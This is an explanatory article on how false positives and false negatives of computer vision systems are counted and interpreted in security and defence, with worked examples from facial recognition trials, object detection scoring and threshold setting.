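# False positives and false negatives of computer vision in security and defence

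## What counts as a false positive or a false negative when a machine reads images?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from photographs, video and other sensor images. Police forces, airports and armed forces use it to search more imagery than their staff could look through. A machine-learning model, a program that has learned from labelled examples, processes each image and returns a result, such as the location of a knife in an X-ray or a face that resembles entry 412 on a list. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the model reports something that is not there or matches a person to the wrong identity. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it fails to report something that is there. False positives can lead police to stop the wrong person or armed forces to list a civilian lorry as a target, while false negatives can let a weapon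 through a checkpoint.

Such systems carry out three main tasks. Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking its position. Watchlist face recognition compares faces passing a camera with stored pictures of people the police are looking for, and raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military name for locating and classifying targets in sensor data. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the first chapter of a textbook on ATR, describes the traditional design, in which one stage picks out anything unusual in the image and a classifier then rejects the clutter and may assign a type to what remains. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes convolutional neural networks, the models behind much civilian object detection,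 as increasingly dominant in ATR too. Along with these networks, ATR has adopted civilian ways of counting errors.

### The outcome table and the basic rates

Errors are easiest to count when the system receives separate items and gives a yes or a no for each. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper for managers of US defence and homeland security programmes, uses an imaginary air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, of which 100 hold a real threat. Comparing the scanner's alarms with what the items actually contain gives four counts.

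| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | True positive (TP): 90 | False negative (FN): 10 |
| No threat present | False positive (FP): 500 | True negative (TN): 9,500 |

The basic rates all come from these four cells.

| Rate | Formula | Cargo scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or probability of detection | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 10 / 100 = 0.10 |
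| False positive rate, or probability of false alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 500 / 10,000 = 0.05 |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 590 = 0.15 |

The denominators matter most here. The scanner raises an alarm on only 5% of harmless items, yet 85% of its alarms are false, because only about one item in a hundred holds a threat. Both percentages describe the same 500 false alarms. Cazares warns that defence and homeland security documents sometimes use "false alarm rate" for either percentage, and for a third quantity as well, so a buyer who reads only "5% false alarms" can't know which one is meant.

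Face recognition has its own pair of rates, which separate people on the watchlist from everyone else:

- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = appearances by people on the watchlist that return the right person / all appearances by people on the watchlist.
- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = appearances by people not on the watchlist that return a match / all appearances by people not on the watchlist.

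TPIR is a form of recall, and FPIR is a form of false positive rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of a commercial system for police use, expresses both as functions of the number of images in the watchlist and the match threshold. A longer watchlist contains more faces that might resemble a passer-by, and the laboratory assumes that FPIR grows in proportion to the watchlist's size while FPIR is small.

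Suppose that Smith and Jones are both on the watchlist, and the system returns Jones when Smith walks past. The officer who receives the alert has the wrong name. The error lowers TPIR, because the system did not return the right person, but it does not raise FPIR, because Smith was on the list.

### How a detector's output is scored

An object detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label such as "lorry" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is not necessarily the probability that the box is right. Software first discards the boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so many systems then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next highest remaining box. Some newer detectors learn to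 produce one box per object and skip this step.

The evaluator now compares the boxes with "ground truth", the boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes the usual greedy procedure, which matches each detection to the true box it overlaps most, if the overlap reaches a set threshold. Each real object can yield only one true positive. An unmatched detection is a false positive, and so is a second detection of an object that is already matched, as *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains. A real object with no matching detection is a false negative.

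In a hypothetical aerial image, four lorries are each 100 pixels long and 60 wide. A detector returns six boxes. Two of them mark lorry 1 and overlap each other with an IoU of 0.90, so non-maximum suppression deletes the one with the lower score, which would otherwise have counted as a false positive. Of the five remaining boxes, one is on a shed. The other four are the right size but are shifted along the lorry's length. For a shift of *d* pixels, the IoU between the box and the lorry's true outline is (100 − *d*) / (100 + *d*).

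| Box | Score | Position | IoU | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 5 pixels off lorry 1 | 0.90 | TP | TP |
| B | 0.81 | on the shed | 0 | FP | FP |
| C | 0.74 | 10 pixels off lorry 2 | 0.82 | TP | TP |
| D | 0.55 | 25 pixels off lorry 3 | 0.60 | TP | FP |
| E | 0.40 | 50 pixels off lorry 4 | 0.33 | FP | FP |

With an IoU limit of 0.5, the detector produces three true positives, two false positives and one false negative (lorry 4), so precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. With a limit of 0.75, the same detector on the same picture produces two true positives, three false positives and two false negatives, so precision falls to 0.40 and recall to 0.50.

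A badly placed box counts as two errors. Box E is a false positive and lorry 4 is a miss, although an analyst who looked at box E would find half a lorry in it. The box is probably accurate enough for cueing an analyst, but not for aiming. Karlson and colleagues simulated a gun turret that pointed at the centre of the detected box, and the centre of box E lies at the end of the lorry. ATR evaluators sometimes use a different rule, such as a maximum distance between the reported point and the true one. Box E would count as correct with a limit of 60 pixels.

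A true positive needs the right class as well as sufficient overlap under the standard rule, which *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) uses to study why detectors miss objects. A well-placed box labelled "tank" around a lorry is therefore a false positive for tanks and a false negative for lorries. A military test may score one output at several levels, for example as a correct detection of a vehicle but a wrong identification of its type.

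Test designers also choose which objects count. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes "don't care" objects, whose detection has no effect on the score, and targets that the system may miss without penalty because they are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. Detecting a civilian version of a military truck can count as correct in one test and as a false alarm in another. Excusing missed hidden targets raises the measured recall, but those targets may matter a good deal to the people who later rely on that figure.

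### Why a detector has no true negatives

With the cargo scanner, anyone can count the harmless items that passed without an alarm. A system that searches a stretch of road or a video frame has no separate items to count. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that looks for buried bombs ahead of a convoy. An alarm at an empty spot is a false positive, but there is no obvious way to count the times the system correctly raised no alarm.

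If one cuts the road into sections and counts the empty ones, the false positive rate depends on the length of a section. If the vehicle raises five false alarms, at five different places, along a kilometre of road with no bombs in it, sections of 10 metres give a false positive rate of 5 in 100, or 5%. Sections of one metre give 0.5%, and sections of one centimetre give 0.005%. Cazares concludes that true negatives do not exist for a system of this kind and that the probability of false alarm does not apply to it.

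Images raise the same problem on a larger scale. A video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about a trillion possible rectangles, nearly all of them empty. If each empty one counted as a negative, any detector would have a false positive rate close to zero. ATR evaluators have tried covering the imagery with target-sized tiles and counting those instead. The ATR chapter argues that this makes little sense for a forward view with trees, sky and a vanishing point. It considers the rate more meaningful when a classifier is tested on a fixed set of image cut-outs, each showing either a target or clutter.

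Evaluators therefore divide the number of false alarms by the amount searched, measured in images, megapixels, hours, kilometres of road or square kilometres of ground. Square kilometres suit a camera that looks straight down, but a forward-looking sensor covers no definite area of ground, so engineers count its false alarms per square degree of view. The choice of unit can make a rate look small or large. For example, on a camera that supplies one image a second, a detector with 0.01 false alarms per image produces 36 false alarms an hour, or 864 a day.

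### Frames, tracks, people and events

In video, the same object appears in frame after frame, so evaluators must also choose whether to count repeated errors on it as one mistake or many. At 30 frames a second, a single rock can produce 30 false alarms every second, according to the ATR chapter.

In an hour of such video (108,000 frames), a detector might mistake a rock for a person for ten seconds and a flapping tarpaulin for a person twice, for two seconds each time. Counted by frame, there are 420 false alarms, and 0.4% of frames are wrong. Counted by object, there are two false alarms, the rock and the tarpaulin. Tracking software that joins consecutive detections into one track and raises one alert per track would give three false alarms an hour, which is the figure needed by a guard who has to answer the alerts.

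Counting by event instead of by frame changes the miss rate even more. If a man with a rifle crosses the view in three seconds and the detector finds the rifle in 30 of the 90 frames, recall is 33% by frame and 100% by event. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted reconnaissance robot, plans to report recall by event for this reason and defines an event as one encounter with an object. However, counting by event treats a detection in the last half-second as a success, though it may come too late to be useful, so an event-based figure needs a rule about how early the alert must come.

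In the British face recognition test, the false positive rate depended on whether passages or people were counted. Its 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 passages. The Corsight software logged a separate appearance for each unbroken run of frames, so a volunteer who stepped behind someone else, or passed two cameras, could produce several. The National Physical Laboratory merged these into one "recognition opportunity" per passage before it calculated any rate. At the most lenient setting in its main results, with the volunteers left off the watchlist, the software raised 48 false alerts, or 1.2% of passages. These alerts involved 27 people, or 6.7% of the volunteers. The rate per person matters more to someone who walks past the same camera on the way to work every day.

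### Thresholds and the curves that trace them

Each of these systems produces a score, and the operator or the supplier sets the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds misses. The laboratory's results, for a watchlist of 180,000 images, show how sharply misses can rise as false positives fall.

| Threshold | TPIR | Miss rate | FPIR | False alerts |
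|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.00% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cuts false alerts from 48 to 2 but roughly doubles the miss rate. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does compared with a missed suspect.

A curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, plots recall against the false positive rate. A system no better than chance follows the diagonal, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner. When the curves of two systems cross, the better choice depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate. The detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the miss rate against the false positive rate,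 or against FPIR for face recognition, usually on axes stretched to make very small rates readable. The third and fourth columns of the table above give points on such a curve.

Both curves need a false positive rate, which a detector does not have. ATR engineers instead plot recall against false alarms per square degree or per square kilometre. Civilian researchers mostly use the precision-recall curve, which does not require true negatives, but precision also depends on how common the targets are in the test images.

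The lorry picture gives a small precision-recall curve. At an IoU limit of 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 keeps boxes A, B and C, with precision 0.67 and recall 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds box D and raises both to 0.75. Lowering it to 0.3 adds box E, which leaves recall at 0.75 and cuts precision to 0.60. Karlson and colleagues note that raising the threshold cannot increase recall but can move precision in either direction, which makes the raw curve zigzag.

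### What mean average precision leaves out

Research papers usually summarise the precision-recall curve with one number, average precision (AP). AP is the area under the curve after a smoothing step that gives each level of recall the best precision available at that level or a higher one. For the lorries, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.25, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0, because the detector misses lorry 4 at every threshold. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625. This score is called AP50 because it uses an IoU limit of 0.50. AP75, which uses a limit of 0.75, is 0.417. Another common score averages AP over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95, and here it is 0.40. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all the classes of object. *Illicit item detection in X-ray images for security applications* (2023) uses mAP, alongside precision and recall, to judge a detector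 for security X-rays.

Researchers can use this score to compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold, but it does not give the error rates at the threshold in use, because AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score in the lorry example leaves the order unchanged, so AP is still 0.625. But the highest score is now 0.46, so a system with its threshold at 0.5 raises no alert and misses all four lorries. Averaging over classes can also hide poor performance on one class. A detector with an AP of 0.95 for knives, 0.95 for scissors and 0.50 for guns has an mAP of 0.80.

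The ranking of real detectors can also change with the measure used. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) tested several models on orchard photographs, and YOLO11n had the highest benchmark score. At a fixed confidence threshold of 0.05, YOLO11n found 1,465 apples, missed 46 and raised 920 false alarms, while YOLOv10n found 1,445, missed 66 and raised 745. YOLOv10n had the better F1 score, 0.78 against 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight and is calculated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). YOLO11n could still be the better detector for some purposes. It found 20 more apples but raised 175 more false alarms, just under nine for each extra find, and many people would accept that trade-off in a search for weapons. These figures hold for one very low threshold, and the order could change again at another.

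The threshold therefore has to be chosen and tested in its own right. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Oksuz and others, who argue that evaluators must judge a deployed detector at its operating threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous sea currents, used one set of images to pick a threshold for each trained model, based on a score that gives recall more weight than precision, and then kept that threshold fixed for the final test. Copying a threshold from a similar model is risky. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), the highest usable threshold varied greatly even between training runs of detectors with the same feature extraction. Some detectors missed at least one pedestrian in the foreground even with the threshold at 0.01.

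## Why can a system with a low error rate raise mostly false alarms?

Most of the cargo scanner's alarms were false because so few of the items held a threat. The effect can be much stronger when police look for a few wanted people in a city crowd. The share of alarms that are false depends on the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the system examines.

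### From error rates to precision

Suppose a system examines *N* people, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*. It raises *N* × *b* × *r* true alerts and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which here turns the probability of an alert given a target (recall) into the probability of a target given an alert (precision).

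For a watchlist of 18,000 images, the National Physical Laboratory put the Corsight software's true positive identification rate (TPIR) at 89% and its false positive identification rate (FPIR) at about one in 5,700. Suppose a million people walk past such a system and one in 10,000 of them is on the watchlist.

- Of the 100 people on the watchlist, 89 cause a true alert and 11 pass unnoticed.
- Of the 999,900 others, one in 5,700 causes a false alert, which makes about 175.
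- Precision is 89 / (89 + 175) = 0.34.

Only about one alert in three is right. An alert is very strong evidence, since it raises the chance that a passer-by is on the list from one in 10,000 to about one in three. But so few passers-by are on the list that the officer is still more likely to be looking at the wrong person.

The same software gives very different results in different crowds.

| Share of passers-by on the watchlist | True alerts per million | False alerts per million | Precision |
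|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,900 | 174 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 890 | 175 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 175 | 34% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 175 | 5% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because nearly everyone in each crowd is not on the list. False alerts outnumber true ones when the odds that a person is listed fall below *f* / *r*, which here is about one in 5,000.

Shortening the watchlist raises precision only if police keep the people who are most likely to pass the camera. With 1,800 images instead of 18,000, the laboratory's estimate of FPIR falls to one in 57,000, so the million passers-by produce about 18 false alerts. But if police cut the list at random, only about ten listed people walk past instead of 100. The system finds nine of them, so precision is still 34%.

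### Perth and the London stations

The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the force scanned 1,380,882 faces in a trial of 100 deployments between June and October 2026. The system raised 292 alerts, and the force counted nine of them as incorrect. The force publishes an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.1%.

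British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports, citing information obtained by Liberty Investigates, that the system raised only one alert across 18 deployments, which was false. The trial had cost over £320,000.

| | Western Australia | British Transport Police |
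|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | over 500,000 |
| Alerts | 292 | 1 |
| False alerts | 9 | 1 |
| False alerts / faces | 0.00065% | under 0.0002% |
| False alerts / alerts | 3.1% | 100% |

The railway system's false positive rate was about a third of the other system's, but its only alert was incorrect. One alert is very little to calculate a percentage from. Both forces used the same NEC software, according to Biometric Update, so the algorithm probably does not explain the difference.

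British Transport Police told Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, that it had set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. The force's guide to the trial gives the threshold as 0.64 and cites the Metropolitan Police's experience as evidence of reliability. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists four London street deployments in early January at the same setting, which produced 33 alerts from about 61,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police recorded all 33 as true, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

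The watchlists look like a better explanation. AAP's *AI-assisted face-scanning tech nabbing wanted people* reported at the start of the Perth trial that the cameras were searching for about 8,000 people living in Western Australia with an outstanding arrest warrant or a child sex conviction. British Transport Police limited its list to people of interest to the force, and told Biometric Update that it had begun with a "more limited watchlist". If the station cameras had found listed people as often as the Perth cameras did, they would have raised about 100 correct alerts. Perhaps few people on the railway list passed through those stations, or perhaps the system missed them; the published counts don't show which.

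A correct alert is also not necessarily useful. Officers identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders whom the Perth cameras had picked out, and the force made 122 arrests in all.

### The choice of denominator

Police forces usually report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, while their critics report them as a share of all alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British group that campaigns against facial recognition, said the railway trial had a "100% fail rate".

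The police have a good reason to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. The result is the chance that the camera will wrongly flag an ordinary passer-by, and it does not depend on how many wanted people are in the crowd, so it is suitable for comparing systems. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate this way and presents it as the agreed scientific method. The rate is also very small, which helps a force that wants public support. But it does not measure whether the system finds anyone, since a camera that never raised an alert would have a false alert rate of zero.

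Campaigners want to know how far an alert justifies stopping somebody. Big Brother Watch gives the example of a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the cameras saw 8,600 faces. Seven of the eight alerts were false, although the error rate was 0.081% by the police method. The objection is fair, but the group's own headline figure also needs some care. It counted 150 false matches out of 175 in the Metropolitan Police's deployments from 2016 to May 2023, but 95 of the 150 came from a single event, the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival.

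The force's later record is much better by either method. A briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077 for 2024–25, so about 0.5% of alerts were false. British Transport Police's guide says that "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" in London were incorrect, which a reader could easily take to mean one alert in 230,000. But the Metropolitan Police raised only about 2,000 alerts that year, so the 230,000 must be faces.

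Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should publish both rates, along with the stops that followed and any errors found later. That would settle most disputes about the arithmetic, but the two sides would still disagree about how many false stops are acceptable per wanted person found.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false alert and C_FN the cost of ignoring a true one. Suppose also that the system attaches to each possible alert a calibrated probability *p* that it is right (real scores often need correction before anyone can read them like this). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

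*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a camera looks for guns at the door of a concert hall, and a guard responds to each alarm only by searching a bag. A false alarm delays the visitor by two minutes. If letting a gun through is 200 times as bad as that delay, the guard should search whenever the probability of a gun is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, even though 199 searches in 200 may find nothing.

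Now suppose that an alert sends armed officers to confront the visitor. A false alarm could end with police shooting somebody who was holding an umbrella, so its average harm might be 600 units. If a missed gun still counts as 200 units, the threshold rises to 600 / 800, or 75%. That is 150 times the threshold for a bag search, even with the same camera and the same gun. The hall could use both thresholds, searching bags when the probability of a gun is above 0.5% and sending armed officers only when it is above 75%.

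Suppliers reason similarly. Corsight's president, Rob Watts, says in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* that a shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year wants an alert only when the system is very sure, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at footage even if the system were "only 90 percent sure". If that 90% were a real probability, it would be far too strict a threshold for the murder hunt, because looking at a piece of footage takes a minute or two.

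The rule depends on the base rate through *p*. The same similarity score may mean a 75% chance of a correct match in one place and a 5% chance in another where listed people are rarer, so a force that moves its cameras may also need to change its threshold.

The rule applies to each alert separately, and the weakest alerts can be much less likely to be right than the average alert. In the million-person example, the threshold was 55. Scaling the laboratory's results for a threshold of 60 to the same watchlist gives about 87 true alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of 63%. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 adds between two and three true alerts and about 125 false ones. Only about 2% of these extra alerts are right, compared with 34% of all alerts at 55. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing a listed person does about 48 times as much harm as a false alert. This ratio is rough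 because it is based on very few false alerts.

### Who bears the costs, and whether to cap them

The rule adds up the harm from errors regardless of who suffers it. A false positive harms the person stopped by mistake, while a miss may harm a future victim. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* describes how police held Shaun Thompson, a Londoner, for about 30 minutes in 2024 after a false match. The force that sets the threshold directly loses only its officers' time and suffers any damage to its reputation.

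The National Physical Laboratory points out that false alerts can also harm people on the watchlist. If the system mistakes a passer-by for Jones, who is on the list, it may record Jones as having been in a street he never visited. The laboratory considers that false alerts generally worry the people affected more than missed identifications do. That is plausible for someone wanted on a warrant, but much less so for a missing child, and the Perth watchlist included missing people.

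The harm from false alarms can also fall repeatedly on the same group. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were of people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to establish or rule out a bias.

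Some critics object to weighing these harms against arrests at all. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that scanning everyone reverses the presumption of innocence, because it puts people who are not under suspicion into something like an identification parade. This harm falls on everyone scanned, so no threshold reduces it, and even an error-free system would cause it. The Metropolitan Police's barrister told the High Court that the intrusion was "only minimal", because the system takes a fraction of a second to delete the data of people who do not match. Accepting that answer depends on whether the wrong lies in keeping the data or in the search itself.

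A less sweeping position accepts the search but limits what a false alert can lead to. Under Western Australia's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Eurasia Review describes a 2024 court settlement in Detroit under which police can't seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a witness who picks the same person from a line-up. These limits protect people whatever the score was. But if a false alert leads only to a short conversation, C_FP falls, and the cost rule then gives a lower threshold, which means more conversations with innocent people. The number of errors therefore needs a separate cap.

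### What one false alert in 1,000 permits

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises keeping the false alert rate at or below 0.1% in most scenarios, which means at most one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass. The College bases this limit on operational experience and leaves the acceptable number of false alerts to the senior officer in charge. It also warns forces that concentrating on recall could produce more false alerts than they can manage. The government has set no limit on the proportion of misidentifications, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

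A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 still allows many false alarms in a real crowd. The following deployments come from the Metropolitan Police's log and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces seen | False alerts allowed | Alerts of all kinds | False alerts recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, 13 December 2025 | 1,824 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
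| Harlesden, 8 January 2026 | 5,940 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Hammersmith, 8 January 2026 | 20,955 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Manchester, 12 December 2025 | 40,766 | 40 | 15 | 0 |

In all four places, every alert could have been false without exceeding the limit. The same is true of the whole Western Australian trial, where the limit would have allowed 1,380 false alerts and the system raised only 292 alerts in total. The 2020 Oxford Circus deployment was also within the limit, although seven of its eight alerts were false.

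For the imaginary million passers-by, a false alert rate of exactly one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alerts and 89 true ones, a precision of 8%. At least one passer-by in about 890 would have to be on the watchlist for half the alerts to be right. A cap on the share of alerts that are false would test precision directly, but British Transport Police would have failed that test because of a single false alert in half a million faces.

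## How is an error rate measured, and how far can the figure be trusted?

The precision figures in the example of a million passers-by depend on one error rate, a false alert for every 5,700 people. The National Physical Laboratory derived that rate from seven false alerts in its test of the Corsight software, and three volunteers caused all seven. With different volunteers, the count could easily have been two or 12. How far the rate can be trusted depends on how the laboratory collected the data, how it knew which alerts were wrong, and how many of its observations were independent.

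### Technology, scenario and operational tests

The international standard for testing systems that recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines three kinds of test.

- A technology test runs one or more algorithms on stored images or video.
- A scenario test runs a whole system, cameras included, in a mock-up of its intended use with a recruited group of test subjects.
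- An operational test measures a system in the place where it works, on the people who actually pass through.

Technology tests are the easiest to repeat, and they suit comparisons because every algorithm processes the same pictures. Scenario tests also reveal problems with cameras and with the way people move. Operational tests include everything that can go wrong in practice, but the testers control very little and often don't know the right answers.

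The Corsight test was a technology test, although its footage came from real streets. In July and August 2022 police ran face recognition cameras on four days in London and one in Cardiff, while volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets walked through the crowds. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used the saved video to test NEC's software. The laboratory behind that study later replayed the video through Corsight's software.

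An error rate measured on replayed video can leave out errors that would have happened live. In Cardiff, heat of up to 33 °C made the cameras fail. Police switched to a single replacement camera without the usual adjustments, and its pictures showed smaller faces at worse angles. NEC's software recognised significantly fewer volunteers in them. Mansfield changed the face detection settings, ran the footage again and brought recognition back to its earlier level. In a live operation, any wanted people the system missed that afternoon would have left before the footage could be rerun.

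### Why ordinary use hides misses

A false alarm in the field often comes to light quickly, when a guard opens the bag and finds an umbrella or an officer asks the man for his name. After a miss, the wanted person walks on and nobody knows he was there. A deployment log can therefore contain true and false positives but no false negatives, so nobody can calculate recall from it. Cazares suggests using historical data or intelligence tips to estimate how common threats are in the field, but the result is rough.

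Even an alert can be hard to classify if nobody establishes who the person was. About 132,000 members of the public walked past the cameras during the five deployments, and the software also compared their faces with the test watchlist. The laboratory discarded those results because it did not know who the people were. Most of the watchlist was real police custody photographs, so some of the matches could have been correct.

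The 401 volunteers walked through the crowd so that the laboratory could count misses, which an ordinary deployment would not have revealed. Testers call putting known people into a crowd "seeding". Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge on each of about ten walks, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when. It ran the video once with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, to count misses, and once without them, to count false alerts. At a threshold of 55, the software missed the volunteers on about 430 of their 3,988 passes.

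However, seeded subjects are more cooperative than fugitives. The laboratory told the volunteers to walk through the area covered by the cameras, to avoid looking down at their phones and not to bunch together. Its staff also took the volunteers' watchlist photographs the same day, while a police photograph may be years old. Mansfield expects recognition to be better with recent photographs. The measured TPIR of 89% is therefore probably optimistic for a real watchlist.

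Covert tests can measure misses at a guarded entrance. Testers carry hidden mock weapons through without warning the staff, which tests the machine and the guards together. But each attempt takes planning, so there are usually few of them, and a short run of successes is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent attempts without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So when *n* attempts produce no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A checkpoint that finds all of 20 mock weapons could still miss about one in seven. It would have to find 300 in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

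X-ray screening allows many more trials, potentially hundreds, because no one has to carry a weapon. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener raises the alarm or lets the bag pass, the software then reveals that the threat was not real and records the result. The method can test an automatic detector only if the software inserts the picture before the detector processes the image, and the detector may then react to traces of the editing. The method also can't show whether the X-ray machine would have produced a clear picture of a real bomb in the same place.

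The most direct remedy is to inspect a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. In the cargo scanner example, 9,510 items passed without an alarm, and ten of them held a threat. Inspectors who open 300 of these items at random have a 73% chance of finding no threats. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the share of unflagged items that hold a threat, which is about 95 items. The scanner found 90 threats, so as far as the inspectors can tell, its recall could be as low as 90 / (90 + 95) = 49%, when it is actually 90%.

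Inspectors could find more of the missed threats by concentrating on items that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose 500 such items held eight of the ten missed threats. Opening those 500 would find all eight, while opening 500 of the unflagged items at random would find about half a threat on average. Inspectors would still need to sample some low-scoring items, because a detector can give a real threat a very low score, and they would need to give each of those items more weight in the estimate. Police can't easily do any of this with live face recognition, because they don't know who the unmatched passers-by were, and the Metropolitan Police's system deletes those people's data almost at once.

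### How wrong labels limit a test

All these methods assume that the evaluator's own answers are right. Suppose a share *e* of the items labelled "harmless" really hold a target. A detector with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* will raise an alarm on most of them, and the evaluator will count each of those correct alarms as a mistake:

measured false positive rate = (1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × *r*

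A test can't confirm an error rate much smaller than the error rate of its labels. For example, if one label in 1,000 is wrong, a detector with 90% recall and a true false positive rate of 0.01% will have a measured false positive rate of 0.10%, ten times the true rate. A perfect detector would have a slightly higher measured rate, which also rounds to 0.10%, made up entirely of label errors.

The street footage nearly had this problem. The watchlist contained about 180,000 "filler" images of some 116,000 people with custody records, who might have included a volunteer. Mansfield looked for volunteers who scored as high against a filler image as two pictures of the same person usually do, then compared the personal details. He made six checks and removed four people from the filler set. If four volunteers had stayed on the list, each had made ten walks, and the Corsight software had recognised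 them on 89% of those walks, the laboratory would have counted about 36 correct matches as false alerts. Added to the seven it did count, they would have raised the measured rate from 0.18% to 1.1%.

Object detectors depend on people to draw boxes around thousands of objects, and those people miss some. Suppose annotators miss 200 of the 10,000 lorries in a set of aerial pictures, and a detector finds 95% of those 200. The evaluator will record these 190 lorries as false positives. If the detector also makes 100 genuine false alarms, about two-thirds of its recorded false positives are the annotators' mistakes.

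It is more dangerous for a buyer when the annotator and the detector both overlook the same lorry, for example because it stands in deep shade. The evaluator then records no error, and the measured recall is too high. Having a second person check every disagreement between the detector and the labels will correct the 190 wrongly recorded false positives, but it won't find the lorry that both missed.

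### Seven false alerts in 3,988 passes

Even with perfect labels, a test only estimates the true error rate. At threshold 55, the Corsight software raised seven false alerts in 3,988 passes, a rate of 0.18% (the laboratory reports 0.17% because it averages the rates of individual volunteers). The standard measure of the uncertainty is the exact binomial interval, the range of true rates that would make seven false alerts reasonably likely.

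If every pass was an independent trial, the 95% interval for the false alert rate runs from 0.07% to 0.36%, and the upper limit is about five times the lower one. At a rate of 0.36%, a test would produce about 14 false alerts on average, and seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At 0.07%, it would produce about three on average, and seven or more only 2.5% of the time.

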